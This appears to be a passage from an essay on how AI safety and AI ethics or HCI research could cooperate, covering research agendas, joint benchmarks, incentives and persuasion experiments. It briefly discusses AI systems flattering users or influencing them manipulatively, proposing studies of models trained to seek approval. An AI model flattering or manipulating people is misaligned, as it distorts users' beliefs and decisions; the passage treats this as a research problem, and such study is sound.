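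Three of the 15 directions concern AI's effects on society, and all three are relevant to epistemic harms: measuring the influence of AI in social media and language models, building tools that reduce polarization, and making sure that AI influences people in ways that are beneficial "or at least non-manipulative". By contrast, the early agendas hardly mentioned such influence.

The other directions range from legal liability and support for whistleblowers to international democratic control of AI. No single research group could pursue more than a few of them. A safety researcher worried about diluted focus could fairly object that an agenda this broad does not help her decide what to do first.

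The way the group chose its proposals also worked against topics that no field treats as its own. Curtis and colleagues dropped proposals that had little support among participants and those that no available contributor could discuss in depth. These rules are sensible for writing a paper. But if nobody at the workshop studied how people's opinions converge, a proposal on convergence could have been dropped for lack of expertise, even though that gap was a reason to include it.

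There is little sign yet of what sociotechnical safety has achieved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it a natural place for the fields to meet, but say it is still unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other safety research. They suggest that calls for sociotechnical safety may explain why some safety papers now mention ethical concerns without engaging with the research behind them.

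### Sharing problems without merging fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a less ambitious proposal: researchers would keep their separate communities and philosophies but work together on particular problems that concern both communities. Their suggestions include developing a joint account of what evaluations can establish and studying how safeguards interfere with each other, since methods for reducing toxic language have sometimes made models more biased against marginalized groups.

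The same approach could apply to flattery. Safety researchers could train several versions of a model that differ only in how strongly their training rewards approval, and HCI researchers could test how each version affects people's decisions over several months. The two groups could do this without agreeing on whether extinction or injustice matters more.

Papers that already combine the fields suggest that combining them is difficult. About 47 percent of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify as bridging discuss discrimination and related harms, compared with 35 percent of papers that do not engage with the other field. Yet the bridging papers were less likely to contribute techniques for making systems fairer. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they fit a broader pattern in which joint papers favor questions of values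 over engineering. It is easier for researchers from both fields to discuss whose values matter than to collaborate on a training experiment.

Roytburg and Miller want stronger incentives, such as benchmarks that test safety and fairness together, conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers jointly, and mixed panels to review those papers. Mixed panels could help with the problem of credit because they would reward work that a specialist reviewer might consider outside her field. Required co-authorship seems riskier, since researchers could meet the requirement by just adding a name. Roytburg and Miller's sample benchmark, which combines resistance to attacks with equal treatment of groups, would not measure damage to users' beliefs.

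Both fields have reasons to worry about losing focus. According to Roytburg and Miller, some ethics researchers fear that speculative catastrophes will draw money and attention away from people AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that cooperation might sometimes weaken AI governance, in which case open confrontation or separation could be better.

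Cooperation also exposes each field to the other's political opponents. An American safety group that took up misinformation in 2025 might have lost grants over it, which would have hurt its work on other risks too. Keeping the fields separate limits that damage, but it also makes it more likely that nobody will replace the lost research. Researchers can reduce the exposure by choosing narrower problems, such as whether flattery leads people to ignore their doctors, which they can study without deciding which political claims are false.

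Research on persuasion provides the best evidence that joint work can succeed. In the experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute, survey researchers alone could not have tested how changing a model's training affects persuasion, and engineers alone would probably not have known how to measure opinions a month later. One institution brought together people from both fields, so they could collaborate without waiting for either field to change direction.
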